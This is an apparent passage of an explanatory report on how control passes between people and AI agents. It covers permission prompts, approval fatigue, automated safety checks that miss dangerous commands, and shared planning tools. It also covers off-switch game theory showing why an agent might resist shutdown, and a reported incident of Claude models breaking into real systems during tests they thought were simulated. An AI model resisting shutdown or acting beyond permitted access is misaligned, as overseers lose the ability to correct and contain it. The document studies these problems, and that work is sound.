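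Claude also stops by itself. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. When Claude stopped, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, clarifying a vague request in 13%, and seeking approval for an action in 11%.

This is evidence that the agent takes the initiative more when a task is harder, as a mixed-initiative system should. It doesn't show that Claude asks at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may be unnecessary. The figures may also be out of date, because automatic mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Making that mode the default probably reduced these questions as well as approval prompts.

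### Do people read the prompts?

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they read the prompts, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous.

An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and the testers knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

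Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't depend on session length.

The testers would also have added little by reviewing the commands that the check missed. They refused only 6 of those 116. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. People might do better if they saw only a few requests a day, but the experiment didn't test that.

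There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% applies to ordinary users. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. They may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing in the test environment could do real damage. The fall from 17% to 5% is better evidence of fatigue, because the environment was artificial throughout. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

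Programmers describe their own habits more favorably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One person complained that having to approve everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

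Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with nearly all checks off. Anthropic's case for automatic mode is strongest for these users, because their realistic alternative is no check. The company's engineers wrote that automatic mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

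### Better prompts help, but only so far

Poor approval decisions are partly the fault of the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and uninformative prompts to 31. A prompt often shows only the command. If the command runs a script, it looks the same whether the script tidies a folder or empties it, so even an attentive user can't tell whether to approve it.

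People did much better when the prompts were few and in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who approved or refused each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven.

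This is far above 13.6%, but the two tasks were very different. Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, so they had reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command among many harmless ones. As with other automation, people probably catch fewer errors when errors are rare, and a good coding agent usually makes few.

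For a second group in Yan's study, a language model approved routine actions and referred the rest to the person. The model referred all seven unrequested actions, but people blocked only 53.9% of them.

A third group set standing rules before the day began, one for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two times out of three. The rules were broad, so "never" would often have blocked useful actions too. But in the private data category, "never" would have blocked nothing the user had requested, and only 10 of 35 people chose it.

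These were small groups in a simulation, with no real money or messages. The result is still a useful warning about standing permissions, because requiring a program to ask doesn't make the person any less likely to approve something by mistake. Salerno and colleagues raise a related problem with programs that learn from past answers. Someone who has approved the same kind of action thirty times may have been tired, so a program shouldn't treat those approvals as a lasting preference.

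### Real sessions

Anthropic also compared harm in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm from actions the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode.

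This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. They may choose automatic mode for different kinds of work, or for projects with good backups. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions, which can be misleading. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 automatic ones. About six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged automatic ones would then be seriously harmful, so automatic mode would be no safer. Anthropic could largely settle this by publishing the share of all sessions flagged in each mode.

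Independent tests have found that automated permission checks miss some of the actions they should stop. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims.

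This verdict seems right. The experiment, the usage data and programmers' own accounts together provide convincing evidence that people are poor at approving a long series of commands. There is only suggestive evidence that automatic mode reduces harm on real projects, and Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems.

### Reviewing the plan

Users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it explains what the agent is trying to do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that plans and previews of file changes give people the most information, while the one-line command prompts that dominate real products give them the least.

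The 39% shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch dangerous ones. In Claude Code, rejecting a plan is also the usual way to ask for changes, so the figure includes people who wanted a different file name or a simpler solution. People who use plan mode may also already be more careful, or have harder tasks. Anthropic could test whether people catch dangerous plans by putting a dangerous step into some of them, as it did with the commands, and counting how many people object.

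Reviewing the plan and reviewing the actions also catch different mistakes. In the online shop, the programmer might read the plan and realize that the accountants need a record of the duplicate charges, so Claude should mark them as refunded instead of deleting them. That is easy to miss when approving one command at a time. But even with a good plan, Claude might make a small error in a command and mark every charge made on Tuesday instead of only the duplicates.

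Salerno and colleagues argue that permission systems should distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. If the programmer refuses a command that deletes charges, Claude may conclude that the command was wrong and look for another way to delete them. The programmer needs an easy way to say that the charges have to stay. Plan review allows this at the start of a task, but the programmer may not see the need until later.

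### Planning together

In plan mode, Claude still does most of the planning. Researchers have built systems in which the user does more of it and can keep changing the plan as the work goes on.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that can browse the web, write code and handle files. The prototype first asks about anything unclear in the request, then lists its planned steps in plain language for the user to edit. If the plan for finding a laptop charger is to search Amazon, a user who knows that only the manufacturer sells the official one can change that step. Once the work starts, the user can pause it, change later steps, or take over the browser and hand it back.

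The agent can also hand a step to the user, but it is instructed to do so only to ask a clarifying question or to get help after its own attempts have failed. Mozannar and colleagues chose this rule through informal testing because they had no reliable data on when to interrupt someone. Horvitz, by contrast, based LookOut's delay on measured reading times. Mozannar's team tested Magentic-UI with simulated users and in qualitative studies with real ones. Such studies can show how people use a shared plan, but not how much it improves their results.

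*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a document editor for scientists with a built-in AI agent. The agent writes a plan into the user's document, with each step assigned to either the agent or the user. For a literature review, the agent might search for papers, the user pick out the relevant ones, and the agent summarize them. The user can run one step at a time, correct its output, and change the remaining steps. MAPGEN's operators built their plans in similar small steps.

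Sixteen researchers tried both Cocoa and an ordinary chat window with a similar agent, using open questions from their own projects. They found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3 for the chat window. The two did not differ significantly in ease of use or in how useful their results were.

People spent 54% of the session just looking at the agent's output when they used the chat window, and 34% when they used Cocoa. With Cocoa, they spent much more time correcting output or doing steps themselves (15%, compared with 3% for the nearest equivalent in the chat window). This is encouraging for anyone worried about the out-of-the-loop problem, because people who correct a list of papers have to think about what is on it. But the study didn't test whether they caught more of the agent's mistakes.

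The chat window was also a fairly weak baseline for steering because it had no editable plan. A comparison with something like Claude Code's plan mode, where the user edits the plan once and then lets the agent carry it out, would show whether keeping the plan editable throughout helps. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such a comparison would help identify which features matter.

In the laboratory, most people gave every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because they had little time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own research and kept more steps for themselves, such as deciding on the main idea, running experiments and reading important papers closely. One usually kept the last step because it concerned what was new in the project, which they didn't trust the agent to handle. Short experiments may therefore underestimate how much of a job people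 want to keep. But the sample was small and probably favorable to the system, since all seven were volunteers who had already tried it.

Joint planning also takes effort. Feng and colleagues cite work by He and others that found that involving users while an agent carries out a plan can significantly improve its performance but is mentally demanding. Some of Cocoa's users avoided part of this effort by running all the steps at once and correcting the results afterwards. That is reasonable when a bad step produces only a poor list of papers, but it would be risky in the online shop, where the last step changes customers' charges.

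## What these designs assumed, and whether it holds for capable learned AI

The designs in the earlier cases differ in who acts first, what causes control to shift, and what the machine does when nobody responds. The table compares the main ones. It leaves out the ten-level scale and the laboratory experiments because they describe or test such designs.

| Case | Who starts | Who decides | What triggers a transfer | If the person doesn't answer | What failed |
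|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LookOut | The program or the user | The user, by saving the appointment | The estimated chance that help is welcome | It apologizes and disappears | Unknown, as no user study measured it |
| Electric Elves | The agent | The user or the agent | The expected value of asking, waiting or acting | The agent postpones the meeting or decides | Early versions canceled meetings wrongly |
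| Remote Agent | People, by sending goals | The software | A fault, or a command from the ground | It carries on | Two parts of its code deadlocked |
| MAPGEN | The operator | The operator and an approval meeting | The operator asks for a plan or a change | The plan stays as it is | Explanations were too long to use |
| Perseverance's AI-drafted routes | The mission team | The rover drivers | The drivers review the draft | The route isn't sent | The draft needed correcting near sand ripples |
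| Assembly robots | The robots or the operator | Whoever has the task | A prediction of who will be faster, or the operator steps in | The robot waits | Robots missed some of their own failures |
| Uber's test car | The car | The car, unless the operator takes over | The operator notices a hazard | It kept driving | It killed a pedestrian |
| Waymo | The car | The car, after advice | The car is uncertain | It waits | Waiting cars blocked streets |
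| Claude Code, automatic mode | The user | Claude, subject to a second model's check | Repeated blocks, or the user interrupts | The blocked action doesn't run | The check missed some dangerous commands |

No single default is safe in every setting when a person doesn't respond. Planning software can wait all day for an answer, but a car that waits at a dark intersection blocks traffic. The designers could choose a sensible default only because they knew a lot about the job.

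These designs also relied on six assumptions about the machine, the person and the surroundings. Engineers could often check these assumptions for a program built from written rules. Checking them is harder for a model that has learned its behavior from data, and some of them are doubtful for capable models.

### Knowing the machine's limits in advance

A designer who divides a job between a person and a machine has to know roughly what the machine can do. The team that won the virtual round of the DARPA Robotics Challenge could write in a table that its software couldn't recognize a hose. Carmakers restricted the first Level 3 cars to slow highway traffic, and Perseverance's drivers set the maximum slope its software allows.

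These designers were sometimes wrong. Nobody foresaw Remote Agent's deadlock, for example, but once it happened, engineers could find the faulty lines of code and say exactly when the fault would recur.

Engineers discover most of a learned model's limits by testing, and some are so odd that no designer would have thought to list them in a table of abilities. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) had language models choose a robot's next step from a list of lettered options. GPT-3.5, now an old model, tended to favor options D and E over A and B.

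Developers also replace models often, which makes past performance a weaker guide. The assembly robots' software could predict an operator's speed from past attempts because the operator stayed the same. A company that switches to a new model every few months has to keep rebuilding its performance records.

This assumption is still reasonable for a narrow job that a model has done many times, such as scoring how easily a rover could cross a patch of ground. For a general-purpose agent, the tests will never cover everything users ask for. It would help if the agent could at least detect when a task is beyond its abilities.

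### Asking when unsure

LookOut, Friday and Waymo's cars all relied on the machine's estimate of its own uncertainty. LookOut asked for confirmation when a probability fell between two thresholds. This works badly if the probabilities are wrong, and language models are often confident and wrong.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold from past cases, so that a guarantee holds even when the model's confidence is unreliable. Ren and colleagues used it in their system KnowNo. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model gives its confidence in each option, and KnowNo keeps those that reach the threshold. If only one is left, the robot does it. Otherwise it asks a person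 to choose.

Engineers set the threshold using practice tasks for which they have marked the right answer. In an invented example, they want to keep the right option at least 80% of the time. On nine practice tasks, the model's confidence in the right option was 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. They set the threshold at the second-lowest value, 0.30.

A new task of the same kind makes ten, and the confidence score of its right option is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. That score falls below 0.30 only if it is one of the two lowest, which has a 20% chance, so the robot keeps the right option 80% of the time, as the engineers wanted. If the model now gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, both pass the 0.30 threshold, so the robot asks. If it gives them 0.75 and 0.15, only the plastic bowl passes, and the robot uses it without asking.

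A poor model doesn't break this guarantee, but it makes the robot ask for help more often. In tests of kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, Ren and colleagues got a correct plan 87% of the time with both GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, but the planner needed help in 86% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 67% with PaLM 2. The guarantee covers only the plan. The physical robot, which used PaLM 2, completed only 76% of its tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

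Training can reduce how often a model asks for help. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained a small language model with a penalty for keeping wrong options alongside the right one. In a simulated grid world with a 95% target, the model asked for help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. It completed half of its missions without help, up from 41%.

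The guarantee holds only on average, as *From Debate to Decision* (2026) explains. A robot that faces 90 routine tasks and 10 unusual ones could meet an 85% target by getting 84 of the routine tasks right and only one of the unusual ones. The guarantee also requires new tasks to resemble the practice tasks. Even calibrating on one year's exam and testing on the next year's may break this condition, and people give general-purpose agents new kinds of work all the time.

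An agent's stated confidence can also be a poor guide to its errors on long tasks. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict errors better than a baseline that used only the step number. Some overconfidence appeared only late in a task, and averaging over all the steps hid it.

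Lin and colleagues also show that accurate confidence at each step doesn't give accurate confidence in the whole task. An agent that is right 90% of the time at each of ten steps will complete 35% of tasks without an error if its errors are independent, but could complete 90% if they all fall in the same tasks. KnowNo deals with this by scoring each practice task by its least confident step, but it again needs practice tasks that resemble the real ones.

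A designer can therefore rely on a machine to ask for help in repeated, similar jobs if someone has calibrated it on those jobs. For long and varied work, the evidence doesn't support relying on the agent's own confidence. Claude Code asks more often on complex tasks, but that doesn't show that it recognizes its own mistakes.

### Whether the person decides better

Friday's calculations treated every user's answer as correct. The assembly robots called the operator mainly when a person would be faster, and Waymo's cars waited for a remote agent's confirmation. In such designs, asking is worthwhile only if the person's answer is good enough to justify the delay.

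How good a person's judgment is depends on the question. Ana knows best whether she wants a morning flight. But on written medical cases, doctors working with an AI have not clearly made better diagnoses than the AI alone.

People can give orders that don't match what they want. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show that if people sometimes make such mistakes, a robot that works out their underlying preferences can do better than one that follows orders literally. For example, if Ana has chosen direct flights thirty times and now clicks on a slower, more expensive connecting flight, the click is probably a mistake.

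But she may want to see a friend during the stopover. A program that has learned only about price and travel time would override a good order. Milli and colleagues found that performance suffers when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, and they suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience. This is good advice for capable AI too, since even a better model of Ana's past choices won't include a plan she has told nobody about.

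Many decisions combine facts with preferences, so it helps to separate the two. In the online shop, Claude may be better than the programmer at finding the duplicate charges, but only the programmer knows what the accountants need. An agent that asks "Should I keep a record?" will get more useful help than one that asks for approval of a database command.

### Enough time to judge

All of these designs assume that the person can reach a sound judgment in the time available. MAPGEN's operators had hours to examine a plan, and Perseverance's drivers could run a route through a simulator before sending it, but the driver of a Level 3 car may have only a few seconds.

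This assumption holds less well for AI agents because they produce so much for a person to check. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions in an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one. Checking them all takes 100 minutes, longer than the work itself. If the next model does the same work in half an hour, checking will take just as long, and the person will either hold up the agent or stop checking properly. Claude Code's testers missed most of the dangerous commands in their approval prompts even without a deadline.

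Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may have trouble determining which actions are consequential. If it is meant to ask only about important actions and mistakes one for minor, the person never sees the question. It is safer to specify in advance some actions that always require asking, such as any payment or any change to a live database, than to leave the whole choice to the agent.

The assumption holds best when a proposal is much easier to check than to produce, as with a rover route or the plan for a programming task. Software can check the commands that carry out such a plan, but then the person has to trust that software too.

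### Listed actions and familiar surroundings

Friday chose among a few actions. MAPGEN scheduled activities that people had requested, under rules they had written. Wang and colleagues' simulated robot had six actions: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle. With such a short list, designers can decide for each action whether it needs permission.

KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the text given to the language model describes every relevant object. If the camera software misses the metal bowl, the robot has no reason to ask which bowl to use. A person who sees "not listed here" among the choices can supply a missing action, but the option doesn't help if nobody has noticed that an object is missing.

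Many AI agents have no complete list of actions. As *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) points out, they are built to analyze new situations and take actions that nobody defined beforehand. A rule against the delete command won't stop an agent from writing a script that overwrites the same files. Limiting access is more reliable. An agent with no password for the live database, and no way to get one, can't change it with any script.

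Learned models sometimes work well in new surroundings. Wang and colleagues calibrated their model on a grid of keys, balls, boxes and doors, then tested it on 80 missions among traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. With help from a person, it completed 98% of them correctly, above the 95% target. But the six actions and four kinds of mission stayed the same, so this was a fairly mild change.

A wrong description of the agent's surroundings can be much more serious. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests in which they had been told everything was simulated. Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real. Designers should therefore enforce a test's boundaries from outside, by cutting the internet connection, rather than rely on the agent to work out whether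 its environment is simulated.

### The off-switch game

None of the older designs gave the machine a reason to keep control. Ground staff could shut down Remote Agent with one command, and its planner could not take this into account. Friday took decisions back from its users, but only because its designers had estimated that waiting longer would harm the team.

A more capable agent might treat interruption as an obstacle, because being switched off would make it less likely to achieve almost any goal. As Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A goal and the ability to plan are enough for an agent to reach this conclusion, even without an instinct for survival.

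*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to give a robot a reason to accept being switched off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 4 points to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −5. Acting immediately has an expected utility of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to someone who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good. Deferring therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so the robot should not disable its off switch.

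Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfect judge is never worse for the robot than acting, and is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad, because the person's decision provides useful information about which it is.

People make mistakes, however. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to any rate of error. If the person wrongly stops a good action or allows a bad one with probability *e*, deferring in the example is worth

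0.6 × 4 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 5 × *e* = 2.4 − 4.4*e*

This falls below 0.4, the value of acting, once *e* exceeds about 0.45. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for that car to offer its passenger an off switch.

The robot has no reason to defer to a person who doesn't read its proposals, even if that person nearly always says yes. If someone approves nine proposals in ten at random, deferring is worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, slightly less than the 0.4 from acting. Approval fatigue could therefore let errors through and, in this model, also remove the robot's reason to ask.

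The robot may also have less reason to defer as it becomes more reliable. Suppose a good action is worth 4, a bad one −5 and a stopped one 0, and the person stops half of all bad actions and wrongly stops 5% of good ones. If the action has a 40% chance of being bad, deferring is worth 1.28 on average and acting without deferring is worth 0.4. If the chance is only 1%, deferring is worth 3.74 and acting 3.91. But if a bad action is worth −500, deferring is better even at 1%, because it is worth 1.26 and acting −1.04.

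### Why a helpful machine might still not defer

The robot in this game defers because it expects to learn something useful. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey (2017) objected that this fails if the robot has the wrong model of what people value. In his main example, a programming error has a 10% chance of reversing a sign in that model. The error causes a loss of 50 points one time in twenty, which lowers the average by 2.5 points, more than the maximum possible gain of 2.

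Adding an off button doesn't help in this example, because the faulty robot calculates that it should ignore the order to stop. If engineers hard-wire the robot to obey the button, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid situations where the button works, the average becomes negative again. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on as little as possible, such as one small, verified module. This is a strong objection, because people need an off switch most when the rest of the design has gone wrong.

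The benefit of deferring can also be very small. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant that estimates a hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with all values equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. A 2% chance of mishearing yes as no, or the reverse, would make asking the worse choice. Asking would also be worse if the annoyance of answering took away more than half a point. Neth adds that some agents might not value learning at all, for example if they give extra weight to the worst case and so to the risk of misleading information.

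A machine that knows things the person doesn't may have a good reason not to ask. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant with some code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

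| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75. Skipping the question about the old code helps the user here, even though the user is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goal.

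If the assistant could tell the user which kind of code it had, the user could make every decision, and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial communication sometimes makes the best assistant defer less. Giving the user more information can have the same effect, so a designer can't assume that a slightly better status display will make the assistant ask more often.

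According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves recognized that a robot might disable its switch, learn what the person wants from another source, and only then decide. Making the machine indifferent to the switch is also difficult. *The Shutdown Problem* proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the button press, even when they have to give up something they value to do so. More patient agents will give up more.

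These results concern idealized agents that maximize expected utility or follow similar rules. Neth notes that nothing in a transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. The theorems therefore don't predict how often a current model will resist interruption, but they show that a machine with helpful goals won't always leave control with people. Designers have to test for this and provide a shutdown that works without the machine's cooperation.

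### Does the tradition carry over?

Feng and colleagues are among those who think much of what these designs assumed still holds for capable learned AI, because they treat an agent's autonomy as its designer's choice, however capable the agent is. They see the remaining problems as largely matters of design. They suggest a training period in which the agent learns what its user knows, and agents that leave some tasks to people who want to keep or develop a skill.

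Good evidence supports part of this view. Better displays and controls helped the hose-connecting robot's operators recover from every failed grasp, and researchers using Cocoa found it easier to steer than a chat window. In both cases, people had useful knowledge and enough time to apply it.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* argues that nobody should develop systems able to write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance, because risks to people increase as users give up control. It favors semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control.

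This limit is sensible in principle but hard to apply. Claude Code routinely writes and runs its own code within permission rules that users can loosen, so whether it exceeds the limit depends on how firmly those rules constrain it. "Some human control" is also a weak requirement if a person can meet it by clicking "yes" without reading. The proposal would be clearer if it named the constraints that an agent must never be able to change.

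A third view is that human control also depends on the machine's motives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want machines that are uncertain about their goals and treat human corrections as evidence about them. Carey's objection shows why this design can't replace a working off switch. A switch isn't enough either, because people often depend on the machine for the information they need to decide when to press it.

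In MAPGEN, an older system, the schedule on the operator's screen was the one the planner was working on, so moving an activity on the screen moved it in the plan. An AI agent's written plan is text, and the agent's later actions may not follow it. An editable plan therefore gives the user control only if the agent keeps to it or something else makes it do so. Designers can check whether the agent kept to the plan the user approved by comparing that plan with a record of the agent's actions that the agent doesn't control.
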